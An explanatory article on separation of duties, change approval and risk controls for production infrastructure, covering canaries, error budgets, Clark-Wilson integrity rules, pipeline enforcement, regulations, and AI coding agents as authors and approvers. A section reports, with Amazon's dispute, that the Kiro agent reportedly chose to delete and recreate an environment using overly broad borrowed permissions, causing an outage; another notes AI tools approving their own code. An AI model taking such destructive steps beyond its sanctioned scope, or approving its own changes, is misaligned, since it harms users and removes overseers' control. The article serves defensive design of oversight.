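# Separation of duties and risk budgets as controls on automated changes to production infrastructure

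## Production changes and who signs them off

Separation of duties and risk budgets are controls on changes to the live computer systems of large online services. Under separation of duties, no one party may both propose a change and approve it (or carry it out). A risk budget caps the total expected harm from the changes an automated system makes in a given period without a person's approval. Companies use controls like these to decide which changes a script or an AI agent may make alone.

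*Production* is the set of live systems that serve real users, as opposed to those used for development and testing. A *change* is any alteration to production, whether to code, configuration, data or capacity. ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services, defines the term just as broadly. According to Amazon Web Services' *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, its definition covers adding, altering or removing anything that could affect a service, even indirectly. A *sign-off* is a person's recorded approval, which must come before the change takes effect.

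### The life of one change

For example, a payment service might send each card payment to the customer's bank, wait up to three seconds for an answer, and show an error if none arrives. This limit, called the timeout, is a single number in a configuration file. An engineer might want to cut it to one second because, when a bank's system hangs, the waiting requests pile up and slow down everyone else's.

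The first step is to propose the change. In many software teams the proposal is a pull request, which is an edit to the file with a paragraph of explanation. More formal organisations ask for a "request for change". AWS's *Change Management categories and priorities*, an older guide that Amazon keeps for reference, lists what to include: who is asking and why, the known risks, how much of the environment the change will touch, a schedule, and plans for making the change and for undoing it. The share of systems or users that a failed change could affect is its *blast radius*, which for this timeout is everyone who pays by card.

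A second engineer then reviews the edit and the reasons for it, and either signs off or sends it back. Suppose this reviewer doesn't ask how long the slowest healthy bank takes to respond, as a good reviewer would.

Then software tests the new value by running the payment service against a simulated bank. The simulated bank answers in a twentieth of a second, so every test passes. Real tests have the same weakness. Google's *Canarying Releases* points out that test environments never match production exactly and that tests probably don't cover every case, so some defects will get through. (Many teams run the tests before the reviewer looks. The order matters less than having both.)

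The fourth step is the *canary*, a small first deployment that engineers or their software watch for faults before the change spreads. The name comes from the birds that miners carried underground to detect gas. Say that 5% of payments now go through servers with the one-second timeout, while the other 95%, the control group, keep the old value. If one payment in five goes to a bank that needs longer than a second, 20% of the canary's payments fail. Across the whole service that is

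0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01,

or 1% of payments, where an immediate release to everyone would have failed 20%. Google works through the same figures for a simple web service, and notes a catch: the canary's errors are hard to see in the service's total. The useful comparison is between the canary's error rate and the control group's. If the two are far apart, the deployment software should pause and roll back, or call an engineer.

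A canary that runs at a quiet hour is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only under heavy load, and one that ends after a handful of requests reveals very little. Strict thresholds can cause repeated false alarms, which lead operators to ignore or disable the canary process.

A change that passes moves on to full rollout, where the usual advice is again to go slowly. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires every nonemergency rollout, including configuration changes, to proceed in stages. *The Rollback Is the Product*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), describes two schedules. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. Amazon starts on one machine, moves to a small region and then to larger ones, and takes most of a week to finish.

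The last step, needed only if the change goes wrong, is a *rollback*, which returns the service to its previous version, in this case by restoring the three seconds. Rollbacks can be routine. According to paddo, the payments company Stripe deployed its payment interfaces 5,978 times in a year, and its software automatically reversed 1,100 of those deployments (about 18%) for failing their checks. Stripe did not disclose how many were false alarms.

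Rolling back a change does not always undo its effects. If a bank completed a payment after 1.4 seconds, but the payment service had already timed out and reported a failure, the customer's money has still moved. Restoring the old timeout does not return it, so someone has to issue a correcting transaction. Sent emails, dropped database columns and released mobile apps raise similar problems. AWS's *Change enablement in the cloud* recommends requiring a back-out plan for each type of change, but acknowledges that not every change is easy to reverse.

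### Why companies control changes

Google's engineers have found that changes account for roughly 70% of outages, according to the *Introduction* to Google's book on running production systems. Thurgood (2018) gives the same figure in *Example Error Budget Policy*, though this is a template Google published for an invented game service and would be weak evidence alone. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* breaks down the triggers of outages using thousands of postmortems (the written reviews that follow an incident) from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages and new configuration triggered 31%, together 68%, while hardware triggered 2%.

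These numbers are old and come from one company. The 70% figure is also the share of outages that changes triggered, so it doesn't measure how likely a change is to trigger an outage. That likelihood could be tiny at a company that makes a great many changes, and the 70% figure would still hold.

A change can also trigger an outage when the defect is elsewhere. In November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large amount of web traffic, made a query return duplicate rows. The duplicates made a file too large for another program, which crashed. Paddo, who collects several such cases, puts the outage at nearly six hours. A reviewer could have caught the problem only by foreseeing that a permissions change would crash a different program.

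Banning changes would prevent most of these outages, but it would also stop bug fixes, security patches and new features. For a long time, companies split these competing goals between two departments. Developers wanted to launch things, and operations staff, who were called at night when something broke, wanted nothing to change. According to Google, operations set up launch reviews, and developers responded with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which escaped review. Anyone designing an approval rule has to expect developers to look for similar ways around it.

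*Site reliability engineering* (SRE) is Google's answer to the split between development and operations. Its founder, who took over a production team of seven there in 2003, defines it as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team". Site reliability engineers write software to do work that administrators used to do by hand. They also settle disputes over how much failure is acceptable by agreeing on a numerical limit in advance.

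That number is the *service level objective* (SLO). Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines it as a target value, or range of values, for some measured level of service. For an online service the measure is often availability:

availability = successful requests ÷ all requests.

An SLO might require this to be at least 99.9% over four weeks. With a million requests in that time, Thurgood's example, the service may fail 1,000 of them. (That allowance is the service's *error budget*, and a team that overspends it may have to stop releasing.)

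A bad change such as the one-second timeout can use up the allowance of 1,000 failed requests within hours. A million requests spread evenly over four weeks come to about 1,490 an hour. With the timeout deployed everywhere, 20% of them fail, or nearly 300 an hour, and the allowance is gone in under three and a half hours. With the timeout deployed only in the 5% canary, about 15 requests fail an hour, and the allowance lasts almost three days.

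The reliability target is below 100% because users would not notice the difference. They reach the service through phones and networks that fail more often than it does. Google's *Embracing Risk* puts the typical background error rate of internet providers between 0.01% and 1%. The same chapter notes that a success rate counts all failures equally, even though a profile picture that does not load is a nuisance and showing one user's private contacts to another might justify taking the whole service down.

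### Three classes of change

SRE tries to take people out of repetitive steps because they get tired and stop paying attention. Change management, which ITIL codifies, starts from who authorises what. It sorts changes into three classes, each with its own route to approval. ITIL has since moved to Version 5. According to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, the new version at first left the guides to individual practices unchanged, and an update is due in the second half of 2026.

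A *standard change* is a routine, low-risk type of change that someone has approved in advance, so it doesn't need a new sign-off each time. Atlassian's *Types of change management for ITSM teams* gives the examples of adding storage, creating another instance of a database, and replacing a failing router with an identical one.

A *normal change* has no such advance approval. Someone has to assess, schedule and authorise it, with effort in proportion to the risk. *Change Enablement*, Metro State University's working guide for its IT staff, calls the person or group who authorises a change the "change authority". For a low-risk normal change, this can be a colleague who reviews it with the help of automated checks. A high-risk one, such as a switch to another data centre, may go to a *change advisory board* (CAB), a committee outside the delivery team.

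An *emergency change* repairs an outage or closes a security hole when waiting for a full review would be riskier than acting. AWS describes a smaller emergency board whose members have the authority to accept risk quickly. At Metro State, full documentation and review follow afterwards, and the university treats a high proportion of emergency changes as a sign of poor planning. That seems right, since a team in a hurry has a reason to call its change an emergency.

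The CAB is the most formal of these routes. At Queen Mary University of London's *Change Advisory Board*, the manager responsible for changes and releases chairs a weekly meeting of the relevant service heads and managers. The board sees only the more significant requests and takes technical advice from specialists. University of Houston's *IT Change Management Committee (CMC)* describes a similar weekly board whose membership depends on the change. Houston's board approves changes itself, whereas the board defined in an older ITIL glossary hosted by CERN only advises a change manager.

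Boards also help satisfy auditors. Regulations commonly require someone other than the author to approve each change, and approval by a committee from outside the team clearly meets that requirement, as does review by a colleague on the same team. The DevOps Research and Assessment programme (DORA) found no evidence that formal outside review is associated with fewer failed changes, and it recommends review by a teammate instead.

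The change to the payment timeout could be normal, standard or emergency. The first time the team makes it, it is a normal change. If the team adjusts timeouts every week, it might get advance approval for any value between two and five seconds that goes through the usual tests and canary, which would make the change standard. If a bank's system has hung and payments are failing, it is an emergency change.

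AWS wants companies to extend the standard class much further. It proposes that they certify a whole deployment pipeline (the software that tests, releases and, if necessary, reverses a change) for a type of change, then let the pipeline deploy changes of that type on demand. It also suggests dropping change tickets for anything that software deploys without a human trigger. For example, when a service automatically adds servers to meet demand, people would control changes to the rule that adds them, but not the addition of each server.

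### Scripts and agents

Approval of this kind works because a fixed script carries out the same instructions every time. An engineer can read, test and approve it once, and that approval is still relevant on the thousandth run. The results may still vary. In October 2025, two copies of one Amazon automation got out of step, and one deleted an internet address record that had just gone live. The resulting outage of Amazon's DynamoDB database lasted nearly three hours, according to paddo. But engineers could have examined the automation's instructions before it ran.

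An *agent* is software built on a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools. An agent told to reduce failed payments might lengthen a timeout, restart servers, add capacity, or switch off a slow fraud check, and it might choose differently on another day. Whoever signs off the agent in advance approves its way of choosing without seeing the changes it will make. The approver can review each action before it runs, which loses much of the speed of automation, or limit in advance which tools the agent may use and how much damage it may do. This is less of a problem when the agent only writes a change and a fixed pipeline deploys it, because a person can still read the change first.

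In June 2026 Vercel announced that coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments on its platform, up from less than 3% six months earlier. Vercel sells hosting for this kind of work, so its customers are probably not typical. As paddo notes, the count also includes previews, which are trial copies that never reach real users, and Vercel can produce one for every saved version of the code. The figure therefore doesn't show how many production changes agents make or how many of those a person signs off. Vercel advertises that an agent can take a change to production with no human involved, but its own repair agent recommends fixes for a person to approve.

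Some companies already use risk to decide which changes need human review. At a 2026 Vercel panel in London, Arthur Viegers of Cursor, which makes a coding agent, said that Shopify and Amplitude automatically review and accept 60 to 70% of their low-risk pull requests without using any developer time. A two-line change to the code that checks users' identities still goes to a human. André Balleyguier of Anthropic suggested judging each action by its reversibility and blast radius.

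Both rules assume that someone has assessed the risk correctly, and an agent that assesses its own changes is like an author approving their own work. A company that lets software change production must therefore settle who may act and how much risk the software may take before a person must decide.

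## Separation of duties: dividing a change among several parties

Businesses separated duties long before they had computers, for example by requiring two signatures on a cheque or keeping the cashier away from the accounts. In 1987 David Clark, of MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned the practice into rules for software in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Until then, security research had mostly served the military, which cared most about keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses needed a policy for integrity, meaning that records are correct and people change them only in proper ways.

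### Clark and Wilson's model

The model starts from the *well-formed transaction*, a procedure that takes data from one valid state to another and never stops halfway. The usual example is double-entry bookkeeping, where a payment must appear in two accounts or in neither. Users may change important data only by running such procedures, not by editing it directly.

Records can be consistent with one another and still show a delivery that never arrived, and software can't check whether the goods are in the warehouse. Clark and Wilson therefore split each operation into parts and give each part to a different person. In a purchasing department, one person submits the requisition, a second writes the purchase order, a third records the arrival of the goods and a fourth authorises payment. If all four records agree, either the goods arrived or several people made matching false entries.

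A programmer who could both write and run a payment procedure could leave out a check and then pay a friend. The model's most basic separation is therefore between the people who create a procedure or certify that it does what it should and the people who run it on production data.

Later in 1987, 38 security specialists met to test the model. Their proceedings, which Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) edited as *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, summarise it in nine rules. Software can apply four of them by itself. It checks each user's identity, for example, and it keeps a list of permissions in the form

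(user, procedure, data),

so that a user may run a procedure on some data only if that combination is on the list. Only a security officer may edit the list. People have to certify the other five, including the rule that duties are separate and the rule that every operation leaves a record in a log. Certification is much harder than enforcement, so one aim of the design was to leave as little as possible to it.

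Wilson suggested at the time that separation of duties could also govern the configuration of computer systems. Companies now use it this way in production, with the delivery pipeline in place of the procedure and the live systems in place of the ledger.

### What the rule assumes

Separation of duties addresses fraud and error. Someone who wants to steal through a software change needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to catch an honest mistake. Both benefits depend on assumptions about the people involved.

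Separation of duties relies on the parties not colluding to commit fraud. If a dishonest engineer has one accomplice among nine colleagues and can choose the reviewer, the bad change gets through every time. If software picks the reviewer at random from the nine, the chance falls to one in nine, or about 11%. Clark and Wilson recommended random selection so that "any proposed collusion is only safe by chance". It works only if the engineer can't withdraw the change and resubmit it until the accomplice is picked. Requiring approval from two reviewers would block the change if the engineer had only one accomplice.

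Against error, the assumption is that the reviewer doesn't share the author's mistake. The share of changes that go live with a fault is

P(author errs) × P(reviewer misses the fault, given that the author erred).

Having reviewers who know different things matters more than having many reviewers. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and a reviewer misses 40% of the faulty ones, so 20 get through. If 25 of the 50 faults come from a false belief that the author and reviewer share, such as one from an out-of-date page stating that every bank answers within a second, the reviewer misses all 25 of those and 10 of the rest, so 35 get through. A second reviewer who has read the same page would cut the 35 only to 29, whereas without the shared belief a second reviewer would cut the 20 to 8.

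### Four duties and a formula

A production change involves four duties: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and verifying the result. For the payment timeout, an engineer proposes a value of one second and a colleague approves it. The pipeline carries out the change, and monitoring software verifies the result by comparing the canary with the control group.

The core of the rule is that, for every change c,

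approver(c) ≠ author(c).

A change can have several authors. If a reviewer adds a few lines to a colleague's pull request and then approves it, nobody else has checked those lines. The safer form of the rule compares sets,

authors(c) ∩ approvers(c) = ∅,

which means that no one may be in both. Review by a colleague on the same team satisfies either version, and nothing in the formula requires the parties to be people.

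Keeping all four duties apart would take six such inequalities, one for each pair, and few teams need them all. The most valuable after the first is executor(c) ≠ author(c), because an author who can also carry out a change can skip the approval. Separating the author from the verifier is less clearly useful, because it removes a temptation to hide a failure but the author often knows best where to look for one. A team can get most of both benefits by having software run the standard checks and the author also look for failures.

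### Static and dynamic separation

One way to enforce the rule is to hand out powers so that nobody holds both. Engineers are either authors or approvers, and

Authors ∩ Approvers = ∅.

This is *static separation*. Under *dynamic separation* a party may hold both powers but may not use them on the same change. The terms come from Clark and Wilson's follow-up paper, *Evolution of a Model for Computer Integrity*, which appears in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (1989). (NIST is the US government's standards institute.)

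*Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) makes the case for dynamic separation using the example of an office that handles invoices in three steps. Clerks enter each invoice, purchasing officers verify that the goods came at the agreed price, and supervisors authorise payment. Under static separation, each group may do only its own step.

Suppose the clerks have 200 invoices to enter and one of the purchasing officers has nothing to do. The static rule forbids the officer to enter any of them, so the invoices wait, even though letting the officer help would cause no fraud or error provided that somebody else verified the entries. The dynamic rule allows the officer to help on that condition. If the officer enters invoice 41, the software blocks the same officer from verifying it, but a second officer can, and the first officer can still verify invoice 42, which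 a clerk entered. Nash and Poland observe that real offices already work this way. For example, a supervisor will verify a complicated invoice and leave the payment to another supervisor.

Letting officers enter invoices as well as verify them fixes the static rule only if the software checks more than roles. Otherwise, an officer could enter and verify the same invoice. Nash and Poland found this flaw in a published proposal for implementing Clark and Wilson's rules with military-style labels. Many companies' access systems have the same limitation, since they also grant permissions by role. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr showed that the standard model of role-based access control cannot express Nash and Poland's rule, because the software also needs a history of who has done what.

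Static separation can also fail without a history of who did what. An engineer might propose a change on Monday, transfer to the release team on Tuesday, and approve the same change on Wednesday. If the transfer replaces the power to propose with the power to approve, the engineer never holds both at once.

Nash and Poland call their own version *object-based* separation. A user may carry out a step on an item if

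1. the user has permission for that type of step on that item, and
2. the user has carried out no other step on the same item.

One way to enforce separation of duties is to attach a label to every item, with one slot for each type of step. A slot holds the name of the person who did the step, or a marker for "not yet executed" or "not permitted". Before each step, the software checks that the user has permission, that the item allows the step, and that the user's name is not in any other slot. If someone alters the data in a way that undermines an earlier step, the software resets that step's slot, and someone has to repeat the step.

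The same label would work for the payment timeout. Suppose Ana and Ben may each propose and approve changes, but only the pipeline may deploy them.

| Event | Proposed by | Approved by | Deployed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana proposes one second | Ana | not yet | not yet |
| Ana tries to approve, and the software refuses | Ana | not yet | not yet |
| Ben approves | Ana | Ben | not yet |
| Ana edits the value to two seconds | Ana | not yet | not yet |
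| Ben approves again | Ana | Ben | not yet |
| The pipeline deploys two seconds | Ana | Ben | pipeline |

Nash and Poland also considered what happens at lunchtime, when the only person present who may do the next step has already done an earlier one. They warn that staff will borrow passwords if the rules stop all work. Their solution is for a second person to redo the earlier step without altering anything. The second person's name then replaces the first person's on the label, and the first person is free to do the later step. This seems reasonable in an invoice office, because re-entering an invoice means looking at it again. It is riskier for software changes. If Ana writes a change, Ben puts his name on it without reading it, and Ana approves it, the label satisfies the rules even though only Ana has thought about the change.

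Dynamic separation helps small teams most. Four engineers split into two authors and two approvers can form 2 × 2 = 4 pairs of author and approver. If each may do either job, they can form 4 × 3 = 12. When only two of the four are at work, they can always release a change under dynamic separation. Under the static rule, they can't if both are authors or both are approvers, which is true of a third of the possible pairs.

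Static separation still has some advantages. An auditor can check it by reading a list of permissions, while a dynamic rule requires a reliable history of every change. Static separation also makes favours harder to trade, because an approver who never writes changes doesn't need anyone's approval in return. Under the dynamic rule, two engineers can agree to approve each other's work without scrutiny, and each change will still comply because its author and approver are different people. They can even split one harmful change in two. For example, Ana adds a disabled setting with Ben's approval, and Ben then enables it with Ana's approval.

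*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon, 1997) found no single accepted meaning for the term and added a further, history-based version. A company that reports separating duties could mean any of these versions, so it helps to ask which one.

### How a delivery pipeline enforces the rule

Most software teams can build the rule into the tools that store and release their code, rather than rely on engineers to remember a written policy. This takes three mechanisms that depend on one another.

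The first is a *protected branch*. Teams keep the official version of their code and configuration on a main branch, and engineers prepare changes on copies. Code-hosting services such as GitHub and GitLab let a team protect the main branch so that nobody can write to it directly and a change can be merged only after someone other than its author approves it. However, an engineer who can switch off the protection, or who belongs to a group of administrators exempt from it, can release a change alone. Clark and Wilson's rule that only a security officer may edit the permissions is meant to prevent this.

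The second mechanism ties the approval to the exact content of the change. Otherwise an author could get approval for a timeout of two seconds and then edit it to a fifth of a second before release. The software prevents this with a *hash*, a short string of characters that it computes from the content and that will almost certainly differ if even one character of the content does. It stores the approval together with the hash h of what the reviewer saw. Before it deploys anything, it computes the hash again and goes ahead only if

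hash(content to deploy) = h.

If the author has edited the value, the two hashes differ and the approval is void. This is a stricter form of Nash and Poland's reset, because any edit clears the approval, even correcting a spelling mistake in a comment. Reviewers spend some extra time as a result, but nobody has to decide which edits are harmless.

In the 1980s, banks had a hand-held version of this, the RGL250, which Nash and Poland describe. It was a sealed, battery-powered device for authorising payment instructions between branches. A clerk typed in the instruction, and one officer from a "Green" team and another from a "Yellow" team checked it on the screen and approved it. The device displayed an eight-digit code, computed from the instruction and a secret key, only after both officers had approved. The receiving branch recomputed the code with its own device, and a mismatch revealed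 that someone had altered the instruction on the way. Several thousand of the devices were in use, and auditors accepted them.

Anyone can compute an ordinary hash, so a matching hash proves only that the content is the same. Because the RGL250's code depended on a secret key, a correct code also showed that the instruction had passed through a device that required two approvals. A pipeline needs equivalent proof, so it must either keep its approvals somewhere authors can't write to or have the approval system sign them with a key that authors don't hold.

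The hash of an approved change may not cover everything that goes live. A reviewer usually sees only the lines that differ, but the deployed program combines them with the rest of the code, which colleagues may have altered since, and with libraries that the build software downloads. If the build fetches the newest version of a library each time, the same approved source can produce different programs on different days. Some teams therefore fix the library versions and also record the finished program's hash, so that the check covers what they deploy.

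The third mechanism is separate deployment credentials. Credentials are the passwords or keys that let someone alter the live systems. If Ana has them, she can bypass the protected branch by logging in to a payment server and editing the timeout there. So the company gives the credentials for writing to production only to the pipeline, which can't approve changes. Engineers can still propose and approve them.

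An author may be able to bypass this control too, because teams often store the pipeline's instructions with the code. If the pipeline follows the instructions in a change before anyone has approved that change, the author can add a line that skips the approval check or copies out the credentials. The pipeline should take its instructions only from the protected branch, so that changing them also requires a second person.

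The company wants different people to propose and approve a change, but all three mechanisms compare accounts, so an engineer with two accounts can do both. Small organisations sometimes accept this deliberately. The manufacturer of the RGL250 suggested that in a small branch a manager could also act as an authorising officer, under a second identity. Separate accounts for one person can still prevent accidents, such as running a test command on the live system. They don't prevent fraud, and they don't provide a second person to check for honest mistakes.

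### What laws and standards require

When companies discuss who may approve a change, they most often refer to four sets of rules: a US government catalogue of security controls, the payment card industry's standard, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and an EU regulation for the financial sector. None explicitly requires a person to approve every change, and they differ in how much independence they require.

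NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is the catalogue of controls that US federal agencies use, and many companies follow it too. Its separation-of-duties control, AC-5, requires an organisation to identify which duties of individuals need separating and to set access permissions to match. The organisation chooses those duties itself, and AC-5 does not specifically require it to separate proposing a change from approving it. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, AC-5 is in the baselines (default sets of controls) for systems where a breach would do moderate or high damage.

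CM-3, on change control, requires the organisation to review each proposed change of the types it chooses to control, and to approve or reject it with security and privacy in mind. A body such as a change advisory board must oversee the process, which implies that people are involved, but CM-3 doesn't require the approver to be human or even someone other than the change's author. CSF Tools' *CM-3* lists the additions for more sensitive systems. At the moderate and high levels, the oversight body must include security and privacy representatives. At the high level, software must also block every change until the designated approvals arrive, as a protected branch does.

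CM-5 restricts who can make changes. One of its optional additions limits the power to alter production systems, which is the closest the catalogue comes to separate deployment credentials. Another, "dual authorization", is the only part of the three controls that clearly calls for human approvers. It covers changes to components the organisation selects and requires that "two qualified individuals approve and implement such changes". NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. Open Security Architecture lists no baseline for dual authorization, so an organisation would normally have to choose to add it.

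Any company that handles card payments has to follow version 4.0.1 of PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). According to PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published*, this version clarified the wording of version 4.0 without adding or removing requirements. Every change to a production system needs a stated reason, a note of its effect on security, testing, a way to return to a secure state, and "documented change approval by authorized parties". That wording doesn't require the approver to be human or to be someone other than the change's author. A separate requirement adds independence by dividing roles between production and the environments where people develop and test, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. The accompanying guidance explains that two people would then have to collude to hide anything.

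The standard is stricter about software that a company writes for itself, but only if people review it. The company must check such code for security flaws before release, manually, automatically or both. If the check is manual, someone other than the author must do it, and management must also approve. "Management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review involves at least three people. A company that relies on automated review alone is exempt from this requirement, although it still needs the documented approval and the divided roles. It seems odd that only manual review requires two more people, but the automated option was probably meant for scanners that look for known flaws, since the customised objective for manual reviews is that nobody can bypass them.

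For companies with very few staff, the standard allows other procedures that hold people to account, such as having a developer use separate accounts for development and production. This arrangement prevents accidents better than it prevents fraud.

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the management of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. The act does not mention software changes, but a revenue total would be unreliable if one programmer could alter the program that calculates it without being noticed. Auditors therefore test the controls over changes to such programs and over access to them.

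An auditor typically samples the changes that went live and asks for evidence that someone other than the developer approved each one before release. The auditor also checks whether developers can deploy their own work. The Act does not require a human or independent approver, but auditors look for independence and have usually expected the approver to be a named person.

Sampling often misses rare violations. If 2% of changes had no approval, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them about 60% of the time (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60). This gives companies a reason to have the pipeline enforce the approval rule. An auditor can then examine how the software blocks unapproved changes and who can disable that check, and rely less on samples.

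The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 is the most explicit of the four about independence. It fills in the details of the Digital Operational Resilience Act for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Article 17 covers all changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems and security settings, and requires "mechanisms to ensure the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them. In the notation above, that is

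approver(c) ∉ {author(c), executor(c)},

except that the regulation applies it to functions and not to individuals. It doesn't state that the approving function must consist of people.

How far this restricts a team depends on what "function" means. If it means a role in a particular change, dynamic separation is enough, and a colleague on the same team can approve. If it means a part of the organisation, two developers on one team belong to the same function, and the firm needs something closer to static separation. The article leaves the meaning unclear. Article 21, on access rights, is closer to the static version, because it requires firms to prevent combinations of rights that someone could use to get round controls. It also requires firms to keep users identifiable at all times and to limit shared accounts as far as they can, which helps with the problem of one person using two accounts.

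For emergency changes, Article 17 requires firms to have procedures with adequate safeguards, and to document, reassess and approve the changes after making them. Under such a procedure, the engineer on call could lengthen the timeout alone at three in the morning and get approval later that day. Approval after the change can't prevent harm, but a second party still looks at what was done.

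## When the author or the approver is a machine

The rule approver(c) ≠ author(c) compares accounts, and many agents have no account of their own. They run in an engineer's session with the engineer's credentials. If Ana asks such an agent to shorten the payment timeout, the code-hosting service records Ana as the author.

### Agents with borrowed credentials

The rule still works up to a point. Ana can't approve the agent's change, because her name would appear as both author and approver. That is the right result, because she asked for the change and gave the instructions, so she would be approving her own work.

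The agent also inherits all of Ana's other permissions. If she can approve Ben's changes, her agent can approve them in her name without her knowledge. If she can log in to a payment server, the agent can edit the timeout there without a pull request. The log will show only her name, so nobody can tell afterwards which commands she typed herself.

Giving the agent its own account corrects the log but lets one person release a change alone. Ana wants one second, the agent proposes it under its own name, and Ana approves it. The change passes because the two accounts differ. Her review has some value against honest mistakes, since she is reading code she didn't write, but it won't catch the error if she was wrong to want one second. It gives no protection against fraud, because a dishonest engineer can tell the agent to write the harmful change and then approve it.

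GitHub closes this gap for its own agent, Copilot. Whoever asks Copilot to create a pull request may approve it, but GitHub doesn't count that approval towards the required number, so someone else must approve as well. In effect the person who asks becomes an author,

authors(c) = {agent, Ana},

and Ana's approval breaks the rule that authors(c) ∩ approvers(c) = ∅.

A reviewer who tells the agent what to change arguably belongs in the set too, like one who adds a few lines to a colleague's pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same GitHub repositories and found that people involved in the AI-written ones were often steering the agent rather than judging its work independently. A company that counts these people as reviewers will overestimate how much independent review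 it has.

According to *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, Google goes further and requires each agent to have an identity that software can distinguish from any person's. The agent must not hold the standing credentials of the engineers who built it, which work at any hour and for any purpose. It gets access on demand, limited to what the task needs. Google also reserves some actions for people, so its systems must be able to recognise when an agent attempts one. A permanent record attributes every action to a particular agent.

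For separation of duties, the obvious actions to withhold from agents are approving risky changes and editing the list of permissions, since an agent that can edit the list can grant itself any other permission. Under a scheme like this, the agent that adjusts the payment timeout might get permission to propose edits to one file for one hour, so it couldn't rebuild the payment database even if it concluded that it should.

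### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, part of AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud, went down while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, and Amazon disputed the account.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the account that four people familiar with the matter gave the newspaper. Engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, though they normally would.

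Amazon published a reply the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The fault lay in a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, which GeekWire reported was in mainland China, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting.

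The Financial Times also described a second outage, involving a tool called Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

Both accounts of the December outage say that an engineer was using Kiro with overly broad access and that Cost Explorer was disrupted. Neither mentions a second person who approved the change. Both report that AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. The remaining dispute is mostly over how to describe the cause. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment, and that the company called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted.

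Amazon is right that a script or a tired engineer could have done the same damage with the same role. (It gave a similar explanation for its retail outages of March 2026, user error with too broad an impact, according to Fortune (2026).) But an engineer given too much access by accident may never use it, while an agent looking for any way to finish its task probably is more likely to, and can act before anyone has read the plan. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, which could be true even if the mistakes are larger.

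Kiro's request for authorisation doesn't provide separation of duties either, because the person who answers it is normally the engineer who set the task. That engineer can catch an unexpected action, but it takes the new peer review to bring in a second party. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all, which is the argument for giving deployment credentials only to the pipeline.

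### Copilot as an approver

A company that requires peer review has to decide who counts as a peer. On GitHub, Copilot could comment on pull requests but not approve them until 1 September 2026, when GitHub announced the change in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone doesn't affect whether a team can merge the change. But if an administrator allows Copilot to approve pull requests, its approvals count towards the number the repository requires, as a colleague's would.

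GitHub limits Copilot's ability to approve pull requests, which is still in public preview. Approvals are off by default. Enterprise administrators can keep them off everywhere or let each organisation decide, and an organisation can leave the choice to each repository. Repository administrators can also restrict Copilot to certain file paths. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, suggests letting it approve documentation and test data but not code for authentication or payments. Copilot's approval lapses if the author then adds a commit (a saved edit).

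A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. The September announcement does not exclude these pull requests. Unless another GitHub rule prevents it, a repository that requires one approval could therefore accept a change that Copilot both wrote and approved. It would be odd to treat the engineer who asked for the change as too close to it to approve it, but let Copilot do so.

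Reviews of this kind were already common before Copilot could approve anything. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests written by agents in public data from January 2024 to April 2026. AI tools reviewed 248,641 of them (8.8%), and in 208,145 of those cases (about 84%) the same product had written the code. People may have reviewed these changes too, since the data covers only AI reviews. A product can also use different models for writing and reviewing, so a review by the same product isn't always a review by the same model.

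### Isolating the author from the reviewer

Google requires the agent that writes code to be strictly isolated from the agent that defines the tests or reviews the result. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that this stops bias passing from one agent to the other and helps to catch requirements that the coding agent only assumed the code would meet.

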